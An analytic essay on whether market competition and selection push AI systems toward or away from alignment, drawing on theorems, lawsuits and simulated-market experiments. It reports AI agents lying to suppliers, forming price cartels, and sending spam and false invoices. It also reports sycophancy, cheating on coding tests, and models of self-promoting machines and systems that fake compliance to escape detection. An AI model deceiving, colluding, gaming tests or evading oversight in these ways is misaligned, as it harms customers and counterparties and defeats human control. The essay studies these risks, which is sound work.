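If the doctor is choosing only between the two drugs, the biases cancel out and the average matches the patient's interests exactly. Collina and colleagues' condition, approximate market alignment, is a general version of this. Some weighted average of the AI systems' values, plus a constant, must come within a small error ε of the user's values for every action and every state of the world:

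|w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₖUₖ + c − u| ≤ ε

Here u is the user's value for an outcome, U₁ to Uₖ are the values that the k AI systems place on it, c is the constant, and the weights w are non-negative and add up to 1.

When the condition holds, the user is at most 2ε worse off in any equilibrium than with a perfectly aligned AI. In an equilibrium, no provider could get more of what it wants by changing how its AI talks to the user. The argument is simplest if the user tests all the systems and then uses only the best one. If the user were more than 2ε worse off than with an aligned AI, any provider could win the user over by offering one. Since no provider would gain by doing so in equilibrium, each must value the present outcome at least as much as the aligned one. The weighted average of their values must then also be at least as high for the present outcome. But that average is within ε of the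 user's own values for both outcomes, so the user can't be more than 2ε worse off.

Adding exercise to the doctor's options makes the guarantee useless, because both companies would rather sell a drug and no weighting of their systems removes a bias they share. The smallest possible ε is 0.15, which allows a loss of 0.3. The patient's result could then be as low as 0.4, which is worse than with either drug. A third AI with the opposite bias, perhaps one built by a chain of gyms, could make the condition hold again.

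Adding providers helps only if they are misaligned in different directions. Flattery may be a bias they share, since any developer that trains on user ratings has a similar reason to produce it. Wang and colleagues found a bias against unwelcome truths in every model they tested, and this may be another shared bias.

Collina and colleagues tested how often a mixture of models matches a user better than any single model does. In one experiment, a language model playing an ordinary person judged 1,000 moral scenarios, and 100 versions of that model with reworded instructions represented imperfectly aligned AIs. The best weighted mixture had about 52% less error than the best single version. When the target was real people's average film ratings, the reduction was more than 70%. A simple average did worse than the best single version on films, so the weights matter. Mixtures of nine language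 models also matched individual Americans' answers to opinion surveys better than any one of the nine did.

They also simulated markets with up to six providers. The user always did at least as well as the theorem predicts, and often did noticeably better when a second provider joined the first.

The theorem makes the strong assumption that users know which AI serves them best. The people who tried OpenAI's April update apparently didn't. The theorem also assumes that providers care about what the user ends up doing, whereas a company might care only about being chosen. And its guarantee covers only the user. If the user is a shop that wants sales, competition among providers gives it an AI that serves the shop well, regardless of how that affects the shop's customers.

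### Falling misalignment scores

Will Rinehart, whom Boudry cites, is more optimistic and argues that competition has already improved alignment. In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, Rinehart (2026) points to misalignment scores, which fell substantially during 2025 for models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but not for xAI's.

The scores come from Petri, an automated auditor that puts a model through realistic conversations to try to bring out deception, sycophancy, sabotage and other bad behaviour. A separate AI model grades the results. Rinehart relies on *Alignment is not solved*, a January 2026 post by Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic. Leike has described the score as a metric "to hill-climb on", meaning that Anthropic uses it to guide improvements. The score is therefore weaker as independent evidence, because models may partly be getting better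 at the test.

The trend also doesn't show that customers caused the improvement. xAI competes in the same market, so its different record suggests that developers' own choices matter too. Customer demand more plausibly explains improvement on some faults than on others. Leike mentions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on coding tests, which paying programmers would probably notice.

Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) says that more capable models have been better aligned on several measures, but that the improvement is too small for the higher stakes that come with greater capability. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* is more pessimistic. It describes current models as pursuing something like apparent success at a task, and attributes this mainly to poor training. Buyers may not correct the problem, because they often can't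 tell apparent success from real success.

### Liability as a penalty

Even when buyers reward a trait, courts and regulators can discourage it by making it expensive. On 14 October 2026, eight US states sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. The states didn't wait for federal rules on AI (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*).

In its lawsuit, Arizona accuses OpenAI of concealing features that make ChatGPT "extraordinarily agreeable" and "uniquely sycophantic" and of designing it to maximise the time people spend on it, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud*. In a statement that appears in Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*, Idaho's attorney general argues that misleading people about safety led them to rely on ChatGPT more, which brought OpenAI more users,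 data and revenue and strengthened its early lead.

The states haven't proved these claims in court. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company had introduced age-specific protections and would keep improving its safeguards, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026).

The states want penalties, damages and the profits OpenAI made from young users who were harmed, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). Taking back profits removes the incentive only if the company expects to be caught every time. Suppose a shop earns $10 a sale and uses El and Zou's Llama sales model, trained with text feedback. In every 1,000 contests, the training brings about 59 more sales, worth $590, and about three more misleading pitches. To cancel the gain, a fine would have to be about $185 per misleading pitch, or about $18,500 if regulators caught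 only one in 100 such pitches.

The shop could also keep the trained model and correct the 26 misleading pitches before customers see them, which would be cheaper. Even if those pitches had succeeded only because of false claims, the shop would keep more than half of the gain. Liability works best on traits that a company can remove without losing what customers pay for, such as making misleading claims. Sycophancy may be harder to remove because some customers pay for warmth, and training against sycophancy could easily reduce warmth too.

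The effect of the suits also depends on their legal basis. Consumer protection law deals largely with what companies tell their customers. According to Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children*, the states want OpenAI to disclose its products' risks clearly, which a company could do without making its chatbot less sycophantic. But liability can also cover harm to people who never bought the product, which buyers tend to ignore. Iowa and Nebraska both cite the intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face's systems.

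Penalizing one company doesn't necessarily reduce sycophancy, because its customers may move to an equally sycophantic rival. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* reports that in December 2025, 42 attorneys general complained about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs to a much wider group of companies, including Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI. Penalties on all of them would do more to reduce sycophancy, but would also have to come sooner than the eight states' lawsuit, which was filed almost 18 months after the April update and eight months after the date OpenAI had set for GPT-4o's retirement.

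### Which traits demand favours

The effect of demand on a harmful trait depends mainly on who suffers and whether the buyer can tell.

| Who suffers | If the buyer can detect the trait | If the buyer can't detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer | Demand reduces it, provided a better product is available | Demand increases it if it feels good or looks like success |
| Other people | Demand increases it if it benefits the buyer, unless the law or the buyer's conscience intervenes | Demand increases it if it comes with something the buyer wants |

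Buyers can come to notice a trait they missed at first as they gain experience with a system. Flattery is hard to detect in a single conversation but easier over a year, so a developer that judged its models by customer satisfaction after a year would have less reason to train them to flatter than one that relied on instant ratings.

Different buyers also want different things. Cowen expects armed forces to reward extreme obedience and effectiveness at killing, and thinks the main danger there comes from the people giving the orders. An obedient model is aligned with its buyer, so better alignment wouldn't protect anyone the buyer wanted to harm. Cowen hopes a large consumer market will counterbalance military demand, but leaves open whether AI models for finance will evolve more like consumer models or military ones. A bank can measure an agent's profits every day, but the losses the agent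 causes other people don't appear in the bank's accounts. Banks would therefore tend to keep the most profitable agents, including any that made money at other people's expense, unless regulators made the banks pay for the damage.

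## Experiments in which AI agents go bankrupt and are copied

A market that copies profitable agents and removes unprofitable ones can change traits that nobody pays for. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with agents that earned money by doing arithmetic. The simulation met Lewontin's three conditions for evolution by natural selection and left out nearly everything else, including any chance for the agents to plan.

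### A market for arithmetic

Each run began with 20 agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before each task. The prompts were rewordings of one original, which told the model that it worked for a service that answers arithmetic problems. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

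An agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for each answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500 units and agents could write as much as they liked. In the token market, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid 1 unit for each token they wrote. Tokens are the pieces of words that language models write, and developers usually charge by the token.

Pilgrim and colleagues removed any agent whose balance fell below zero. To replace it, they picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation". They ran each market ten times.

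At first, agents lost about the same amount per round in both markets. An agent that got 37% of its answers right could expect to lose 215 units a round in the accuracy market, and one that wrote 309 tokens lost 209 a round in the token market. Either would typically go bankrupt in the fifth round. To break even, an agent had to get 80% of its answers right in the accuracy market or write no more than 100 tokens in the token market.

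| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Token market | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The changes in the prompts were easy to understand. Late in the accuracy market, prompts included instructions to work step by step and double-check calculations. Late in the token market, one prompt began "You are a silent calculator" and another made silence mandatory.

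No agent could have planned its survival, because the agents didn't know the payment rule, their own balance or that they could go bankrupt. They had no memory of earlier rounds and never learned whether an answer was right. The model that rewrote the prompts didn't know the rules either, so the market affected the prompts only by determining which ones survived. Pilgrim and colleagues offer the result as evidence in Boudry's dispute with Müller and colleagues, but it is consistent with both positions, because nobody chose inaccurate agents but people did write the payment rule that produced them.

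### Why accuracy collapsed

Accuracy fell by almost three-quarters in the token market, where it had no effect on an agent's balance. The researchers had switched off the model's separate reasoning mode, so an agent could work through a long multiplication only by writing out the steps, and agents that wrote less also calculated less.

Accuracy and token use are therefore correlated. Across all 1,751 agents in the experiment, the correlation was 0.82, so differences in token use account for about two-thirds of the variation in accuracy (0.82² ≈ 0.67). The correlation was nearly as strong, at 0.78, in the runs without selection, so it comes from the model and not from the market. In Sober's terms, the token market selected for brevity and favored less accurate agents only as a side effect.

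A penalty for errors could have prevented the collapse if buyers had detected enough of them. Suppose a market charges for tokens and also fines wrong answers. An agent typical of the last round in the accuracy market spends 283 more units on tokens per answer than one typical of the last round in the token market, but makes 84 fewer errors per 100 answers. The accurate agent is more profitable if the fine averages more than about 337 units across all errors, caught or not (283 / 0.84). With a fine of 500, buyers would have to catch about two-thirds of the errors. If they caught only half, the agent from the token market would still be more profitable, even though it is wrong nine times out of ten.

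Multiplication is easy to check, but many firms pay by the token for work they rarely check. Pilgrim and colleagues think selection for low token use could lower the quality of that work too. They also expect selection to produce other correlated traits that are harder to foresee. As one example, they cite a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code, and the models became misaligned in many ways unrelated to code.

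### What the runs without selection rule out

Rewriting alone might have changed the agents. If Claude tends to make prompts longer and more careful when rewriting them, accuracy will rise even without market rewards. To measure this effect, Pilgrim and colleagues added a neutral condition without payments or bankruptcies. In each round, they replaced two randomly chosen agents with rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents.

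Accuracy in the neutral condition rose from 38% to 67%, and token use rose too. With only ten runs, neither change was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.117 and 0.129), but the researchers don't rule out some bias towards more elaborate prompts. In the last round, the token market differed clearly from the neutral condition in both accuracy and token use. The accuracy market was significantly more accurate than the neutral condition, but their token use was too similar to attribute the accuracy market's rise in token use to selection.

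If the drift in the neutral condition is real, rewriting could account for up to half of the 57-point gain in the accuracy market. The true share is probably smaller, because the accuracy market replaced only 0.74 agents a round, compared with two in the neutral condition, so rewriting happened less often. In the token market, the drift would have raised accuracy while selection lowered it, so the effect of selection is better measured by the 57-point gap between that market's final accuracy and the neutral condition's than by the 27-point fall.

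This test could miss a bias if Claude exaggerates whatever a prompt already emphasises, for example by turning a request for short answers into a ban on words over a few rewrites. The neutral runs might not reveal this because they began with an ordinary prompt. Starting some of them with terse prompts from the token market would reveal it.

The agents' family trees are separate evidence of selection. Every agent descends from one of the 20 founders, and in the neutral condition chance alone reduced these 20 lines to an average of 6.7. The token market replaced agents at almost exactly the same rate, but an average of only 1.3 lines survived, and in eight of the ten runs every agent in the last round descended from a single founder. In the accuracy market, where fewer agents went bankrupt, an average of 5.1 lines survived.

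The experiment used one model and one kind of task, and the agents never traded or communicated. It shows that a simple payment rule can be enough to produce selection, but gives little idea of how strong selection would be in a real market.

### When agents know how they survive

In an earlier experiment that combined selection with deliberate strategy, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), groups of 12 agents played a donation game for 12 rounds. In each round, a donor could give some of its resources to a recipient, who received twice the amount given. Everyone gained if all were generous, but each agent did better in the short run by keeping everything. Donors could see how recipients had recently treated others.

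The agents' instructions said that only the best-performing half would survive. The richer half survived to the next generation, and six newcomers read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own versions. This process continued for ten generations.

The outcome depended on the model. Cooperation grew in three of the five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and declined in all five with GPT-4o. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, it made some gains that later collapsed. The three successful Claude runs began with average donations of 50% to 54%, and the other two began with 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation can't start below some threshold, but five runs are weak evidence for this.

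Donors could also spend their own resources to take some away from a recipient. The option to punish somewhat helped the Claude groups, which hardly ever used it. Gemini's agents used it in 14% of their encounters and became much poorer.

The population of agents in this experiment did undergo selection, but selection may not have caused the change. Claude's newcomers were often more generous than the survivors they learned from, and GPT-4o's were often less generous. That could produce the same trends even if survival were random, and Vallinder and Hughes did not run a control in which it was. All three models are now old, so the finding that models differ is more likely to hold today than the ranking of these three.

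### Agents that rewrite themselves

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai et al., 2026) describes its results in evolutionary terms, but no agent in the experiment is eliminated or copied. Two agents compete for a contract, and each has a private profile of its real costs and abilities. In one of the 50 scenarios, a client wants an online shop built within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder needs 21 days and the other needs $6,500, so neither can truthfully promise what the client wants. GPT-4o plays the client and separately checks the bids against the private profiles.

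After a contest, the agent learns whether it won, reflects on why and rewrites its own instructions. Ying and colleagues allowed one such rewrite. When the instructions contained nothing about deception, the six models' win rates rose from 2–10% to 20–48%. The share of statements containing a falsehood also rose for every model, for example from 64% to 78% for GPT-5.

The agents told at least one falsehood in 84% to 94% of contests before rewriting anything and in 90% to 98% afterwards, so the rewrite mostly made already deceptive agents more deceptive. The starting win rates are also strangely low, since an average bidder should win half of all two-bidder contests. Some of the improvement may therefore come from whatever made the first bids so unsuccessful.

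Ying and colleagues also urged some agents to win honestly and others to deceive. In a smaller set of contests, Gemini 2.5 Pro won every time after the honest advice. But by the researchers' count, it made over five distinct false claims per contest, more than agents that had received no advice. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether honest bidding can win. Among the agents urged to deceive, Gemini and Qwen developed their instructions in a single scenario and then won with them in all nine others.

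This is individual learning, and it is fast because the agent knows its goal and can reason about what went wrong. In its reflections, Gemini explicitly chose deception in 80% of turns. Selection could still favor the bidders that learned to deceive if clients gave them more work and nobody checked their promises.

A model can also redesign the agents by rewriting their instructions. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products, and with some instructions they charged more than a monopolist would. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026) used a model to improve such instructions. Two GPT-5.2 agents each sold one product and could see each other's prices, but not each other's costs or profits. After they had competed in four markets for 30 periods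 each, another model read both sellers' records and rewrote a single set of advice that both used in the next round.

After three rewrites, total profit hadn't changed significantly, because the sellers had priced above the competitive level from the beginning. But their prices were steadier, and each seller's profit was closer to its share under a monopoly (p = 0.03). The pattern also appeared in four new markets. The advice was to follow a competitor's price increases, keep a steady discount and avoid matching prices exactly.

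Neither seller could go bankrupt, and both had the same advice, so there was no difference for selection to act on. Having a model read both competitors' books and try to raise their combined profit is more like advising a cartel than like market competition. The setup is still realistic in one respect, since two firms could easily rent their pricing agents from the same supplier.

### Simulated vending machines

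Competition favors firms whose conduct makes money, and simulated businesses provide some evidence about which conduct does. In a benchmark from the research group Andon Labs, an AI agent gets $500 and a vending machine and tries to make as much money as it can in a simulated year. In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports four Arena games between those three models. GPT-6 Sol won three and ended with $10,530 on average, compared with $8,094 for Claude Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7. All three lied to suppliers. The researchers counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed it had made the number up.

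The models also ran machines alone, six times each. The table adds two earlier models.

| Model | Average final balance, alone | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented competing quotes, proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
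| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected collusion about 30 times |

Opus 5.5 once got a lower price by lying. It told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00 for sodas when it was paying $1.35, and the supplier matched the false price. But GPT-6 Astra, which never lied, earned the most, so its use would spread if firms grew in proportion to these balances. It may have earned the most because it is better at business. Isolating the effect of lying would require running the same model with and without it.

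Opus 5.5 also earned less than Opus 5, but refusing to collude can't explain the gap, because the balances in the table come from games without competitors. The gap may not be real, since Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a margin of about $2,100 either way for Opus 5's balance alone. Cartels in the Arena were unreliable. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces with its rivals.

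The balances don't include the fees for using the AI, which are $810 per simulated year for GPT-6 Astra and $104 for GPT-6 Sol. Subtracting these fees shrinks the honest model's lead from about $1,090 to $380. A smaller business than this one might therefore grow faster with the model that lies, just as agents in the token market did better by being cheap.

No agent goes out of business or gets copied in Vending-Bench, and the models' conduct has changed mainly through redesign. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no deception by that model in May, though the model still joined price cartels and made less money than its predecessors. In June, Anthropic's next model moved back towards the earlier misconduct, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). By September, Opus 5.5 was refusing to collude.

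### Real businesses

Agents have done worse with real customers. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), each of seven models had $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. Together they sent 2,797 spam emails and $12,431 in false invoices, and earned nothing. After email providers blocked its messages, Qwen 3.8 sent most of the invoices, billing strangers for work it hadn't done. The researchers voided every invoice immediately, so the result doesn't show that fraud would fail. They spent about $2,800 running the models, far more than the agents' businesses could have repaid.

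On 30 November 2026, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* launched 15 AI-run firms under stricter rules. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), three models each started five firms with $1,000 per firm, and could not contact strangers to make sales or rely on human help. All 15 firms lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with an average loss of $89, although its firms sold nothing. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 sales and lost about $203 per firm, while Gemini 4 Neon made one sale and lost about $256 per firm.

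Investors who copied the most profitable firm after those 77 hours would have copied one that had lost $18 and had no customers. The token market had a similar problem. In both cases, a rule that counts costs before any benefits have appeared rewards agents for doing little.

### Prompts or preferences

None of these experiments changed a model's weights. The silent calculators in the last round of the token market ran on the same model as their wordier ancestors, and deleting their prompts would have restored the original behaviour. El and Zou's sales agents differed because training had changed their models' weights.

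An agent includes its instructions, though, so a lasting change to its prompt can change what it is disposed to do. Whether that change amounts to a new preference depends on how widely it applies. Pilgrim and colleagues used only arithmetic, but someone could ask the silent calculators to summarise a contract and see whether they still skip the work. The advice in Tian's study and the bidding strategies in Ying and colleagues' study carried over to new cases, but only within the same kind of task.

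Prompts may be the more important form of inheritance for firms that rent their AI, because these firms can't alter the model's weights but can copy their best agents' instructions into every new branch.

### What a test with firms would need

If firms were the competing units in Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment, a bankruptcy would remove a firm and all its agents. The replacement firm would copy a successful firm's prompts, memory and division of work, with small changes. The firms would need to have different aims but run on the same model. Otherwise, as in Vending-Bench, a difference in ability could be mistaken for a difference in aims.

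The researchers would need to record which agents each firm keeps and copies, so that they could use the Price equation to separate selection between firms from changes inside them. In some runs, they should close firms at random to show what copying and rewriting do on their own. Customers should eventually be able to discover poor work and leave, because the profit from a false promise depends on how long it goes unnoticed.

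Such a test would be expensive but feasible. It could use 20 firms, 25 rounds and 30 runs, as the arithmetic experiment did, with each round being a simulated year of Vending-Bench. That comes to 15,000 firm-years. At $104 per firm-year, running the test with GPT-6 Sol would cost about $1.6 million, and more if firms had several agents. Shorter rounds would cost less, but they could end before a firm's investments pay off, which would favour firms that never invest.

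## When buyers cannot see what an AI promotes

Pilgrim and colleagues charged their agents for tokens and wrong answers, which are easy to count. It is harder to tell whether an AI is using part of its work to get more copies of itself made. For example, a purchasing agent might order slightly more AI than its firm needs, or a coding agent might write software that only agents like itself can maintain.

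*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models whether prices in a competitive market would contain such systems. In this model, which Hadfield and Koh summarised, machines end up making only machines. The result depends on how well buyers can see what each machine does. The January 2024 draft appears to be the latest.

### Machines that copy themselves

The economy in the model has machines, electricity and a consumption good. Each firm runs one machine, which wears out after one period. Its output can become either consumption goods or new machines, one for one. The owner decides how much electricity the machine gets, but the machine's software controls how the output is divided. Ely and Szentes regard this as a best case for people, because they can always unplug a machine. The two have in mind both robots that build robots and AI systems that help train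 other AI systems.

Each AI has a type, given by a number h. It uses its first h units of output to make copies of itself, including its software, and turns the rest into consumption goods.

The supply of electricity is fixed, so each extra machine adds less output than the one before. Suppose, for example, that n machines sharing 100 units of electricity per period produce 400n/(n + 100) units of output.

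| Machines | Total output | Needed to replace the machines | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 133 | 50 | 83 |
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 267 | 200 | 67 |
| 300 | 300 | 300 | 0 |

People get the most consumption goods when there are 100 machines and each makes one copy of itself and one consumption good, so the efficient type is h = 1. A machine with a lower h doesn't fully replace itself, and one with a higher h makes more copies than the economy needs. With 300 machines, the economy produces 50% more than with 100, but people get no consumption goods.

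In a market equilibrium, firms make exactly as much as others want to buy, and no firm earns more than its costs. In the example, a machine, a unit of electricity and a consumption good can all cost 1. A firm then spends 2 on a machine and a unit of electricity, and earns 2 by selling a copy of the machine and a consumption good.

An equilibrium is evolutionarily stable if machines with altered software can't multiply faster than normal ones while they are too few to affect prices. Normal machines replace themselves one for one, so an altered type spreads if each of its machines leaves more than one surviving copy on average. The alteration can be a copying error, and the model doesn't require machines to want to spread.

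Every owner in the model seeks profit, so selection for profit-seeking firms wouldn't solve the problem. A firm whose machine has h = 1.01 sells 1.01 machines and 0.99 consumption goods. If buyers pay 1 for each machine, the firm earns 2, the same as its competitors, so its profit-seeking owner has no reason to object.

### Full transparency and none

If buyers can see each machine's type, every type can have its own price. Every market equilibrium is then efficient, but some are unstable. If buyers pay 1 for every type, owners are as willing to run self-promoting machines as any others, and the self-promoting machines multiply.

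A low price keeps firms from running machines with h above 1, where h is the number of copies a machine makes. Ely and Szentes show this by setting the price of every such machine at zero. A firm running a machine with h = 1.01 would then spend 1 on electricity to make 1.01 worthless copies and 0.99 consumption goods. The firm would lose money, so its owner leaves the machine switched off.

The first theorem therefore establishes that a stable, efficient equilibrium exists under full transparency, but not that transparency guarantees one. A guarantee also requires buyers to be unwilling to pay for self-promoting machines while these are still rare and hardly anyone has traded them.

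If buyers can see nothing about what a machine promotes, all machines have the same price and get the same amount of electricity. The efficient equilibrium is then unstable, because a type that spends all its output on copies of itself doubles each generation and outgrows a type that makes 1.01 copies, which grows by only 1%.

The only stable equilibrium has 300 machines. Each machine gets a third of a unit of electricity, which is just enough to make one unit of output. No machine can make more than one copy, so no type can outgrow the others. A machine that set aside anything for people would make less than one copy, and its line would die out.

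This equilibrium looks fragile outside the model. Machines and electricity both cost nothing, so owners are willing to run the machines but gain nothing by it. Anyone who could find or build a machine of the efficient type would make a large profit, because it could turn free electricity into goods that people want. The model rules this out by assuming that buyers can't tell the types apart and people can't rewrite the software.

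### Noisy signals

The third case is the most realistic. Before buying a machine, everyone sees a signal of how many machines its maker produced. The signal equals the true number plus a random error between −a and a, so it is precise when a is small.

In the efficient equilibrium, every machine makes one copy, so all signals fall between 1 − a and 1 + a. Buyers believe every machine with a signal in this range is the efficient type and pay the same price for each. A signal above 1 + a reveals a self-promoter. In the worst case for the self-promoter, buyers then destroy all the copies it has just made.

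A machine that makes h copies escapes exposure if its error is no greater than 1 + a − h. Its growth factor is therefore at least

h × G(1 + a − h)

where G(x) is the probability that the error is x or less. If the machine makes a small number of extra copies, d, its gain is proportional to d. Buyers catch it only if the error is within d of its maximum. When errors that large are rare enough, the risk shrinks faster than d does, so a small enough self-promoter always gains more than it loses.

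Ely and Szentes prove this with the slope of the growth formula, G(1 + a − h) − h × g(1 + a − h), where g is the density of the error. At h = 1, the first term is 1, and the second is zero if the density falls continuously to zero at the largest possible error. The slope is then 1, so growth rises above 1 as soon as h does, no matter how small a is. In their third theorem, the unique stable equilibrium is again the one in which machines make only machines.

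Suppose the density is triangular, highest at zero and falling linearly to zero at −a and a. The probability of an error within d of the maximum is d²/(2a²). If a = 0.1 and h = 1.01, this probability is 0.01²/(2 × 0.1²), or 0.5%. The growth factor is at least 1.01 × 0.995 = 1.00495, so the type doubles in about 140 generations.

Doubling the number of extra copies quadruples the risk of exposure. At h = 1.02, the formula gives 1.02 × 0.98 = 0.9996, so growth is no longer certain. The signal detects only machines that promote themselves heavily.

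The next table extends the example to show the fastest-growing type at each level of precision, assuming buyers destroy all the copies they can. The last column shows how long that type would take to grow from one machine in a million to half of all machines if its advantage stayed constant.

| Largest error in the signal | Extra copies made by the fastest-growing type | Growth per generation | Generations to reach half |
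|---|---|---|---|
| No signal at all | 100% | 100% | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.8% | 1.9% | 720 |
| 0.1 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 2,800 |
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 0.005% | 276,000 |

A signal ten times as precise slows the spread about a hundredfold. The theorem holds for any imperfect signal of this kind, but when the signal is very precise, the pressure is so weak that almost any other influence would matter more. If a generation lasts a week, 2,800 generations take more than 50 years, and developers would probably replace the software many times before then. Agents that copied themselves every hour would reach 2,800 generations in about four months.

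In a world without catastrophe, the model can show only the direction of the pressure, which is towards machines that use slightly more of the economy's output to copy themselves.

### What the proof needs

The proof depends on the shape of the noise as well as its size. If all errors between −a and a are equally likely, the density drops abruptly at the edge instead of fading to zero, and the probability of an error within d of the maximum is d/(2a). With a = 0.1 and h = 1.01, buyers catch the machine 5% of the time, and the formula gives 1.01 × 0.95 = 0.9595. For uniform noise with a below 0.5, the result is below 1 whenever h is above 1.

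The proof then no longer shows that the efficient equilibrium is unstable. The equilibrium may still be unstable, because the formula assumes buyers destroy every copy they can link to a suspicious signal. If they only paid less for those copies, the self-promoter might still spread. Ely and Szentes exclude uniform noise by requiring a continuous density.

If the noise in the signal follows a bell curve, errors can be any size, so no signal, however high, can prove that a machine isn't of the efficient type. Buyers in the model would pay the same for a machine with a signal of 50 as for one with a signal of 1, just as if they had no signal at all.

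Real buyers would be more suspicious if they knew that some self-promoters existed. In the triangular example, a machine with h = 1.01 is three times as likely as an efficient one to give a signal of 1.095. That hardly matters when only one machine in a million is a self-promoter. But if one in ten were a self-promoter, so would be a quarter of the machines with that signal, and buyers might begin to pay less for any machine that gave it. Self-promoters could then stop spreading before they took over the market. Ely and Szentes consider only equilibria in which every machine has the same software, so their theorem doesn't cover a market where self-promoters survive as a minority.

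They also compare equilibria without tracing how an economy would move from one to the other. If people kept 1.1 as a fixed limit, destroyed all copies with signals above it and scrapped surplus machines at random, the type making 1% too many copies would grow fastest, so the waste would stay small. If people instead compared each machine with the current average, the limit would rise as self-promoters spread, and a type making slightly more copies could then spread too.

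### Costs and contracts

Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a response to the earlier draft, recommends dropping the model's assumption of constant returns to scale, under which doubling both machines and electricity doubles output. Rising costs would then make it harder for machines to keep multiplying. But this would probably affect how far self-promoters spread more than whether they start to spread, because all the machines would face the same costs and self-promoters would still make more copies than the rest.

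The post also proposes contracts that would give machines a reason to behave, instead of only destroying the misaligned ones that people detect. The January 2024 draft models an AI as a fixed rule for dividing output, so no payment could change what it does. Contracts make more sense for AI systems that respond to rewards, provided the people paying can tell whether the system has done what the contract requires.

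Another suggestion is to let mutants multiply at the expense of other machines instead of people. If machines mainly displaced each other, consumption might fall less. A model with several kinds of machine could test this, but Ely and Szentes's model has only one kind.

### Clean copies, pooled records and recalls

Ely and Szentes assume that a machine installs its own software on every machine it makes. Firms could break this link by wiping some new machines at random and installing approved software. In the example with a = 0.1, the fastest-growing type gains only about 0.5% a generation when buyers destroy all the copies they can, so also wiping one new machine in 200 would be just enough to cancel the gain. Without any signal, a type that doubled every generation would keep spreading unless firms wiped at least half of the new machines.

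If people control copying, as Boudry and Friederich expect, they could therefore remove a self-promoting trait without identifying it, provided the approved software does not have the trait. If the developer missed it, every installation would bring it back.

In the model, each machine also gives only one signal, and buyers never combine their records. In the triangular example, a single signal can't reliably separate h = 1.01 from h = 1, because the typical error is about 0.04. Averaging the signals of 150 machines with the same software reduces the typical error to about 0.003, enough to make the difference fairly clear. A developer with thousands of copies in use could do this easily, but customers with only a few machines each would have to share their records.

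The model also leaves out recalls. When a signal exposes one machine, buyers can destroy the copies that machine has made, but other machines with the same software keep working. Among 1,000 machines with h = 1.01, the probability that at least one gives an impossible signal in a given generation is over 99%. A rule that withdrew all machines with the same software after one such signal would therefore remove them quickly. Only much smaller deviations would be likely to escape, and they spread much more slowly.

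AI developers sometimes withdraw a model entirely. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, trained for long-running tasks, that failed during limited internal use in new ways that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests based on these failures, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model this way once others have downloaded copies.

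### False alarms and small deviations

Recalls would do more harm in practice than in Ely and Szentes's model, because real tests produce false alarms. In the model, an efficient machine never gives a signal above 1 + a, so a recall of every machine with a signal above that limit destroys no efficient ones.

In Lo and Zhao's model, very strong penalties can backfire because the evaluator sometimes gives compliant systems bad ratings. In one example, the evaluator is wrong 10% of the time. Complying reduces an AI system's growth by 10%, faking compliance reduces it by 15%, and escaping human control reduces it by 20%. Compliant systems grow fastest if a bad rating removes between about 12% and 56% of a system's copies. If a bad rating removes 90%, systems that fake compliance, which always pass, grow faster than compliant ones.

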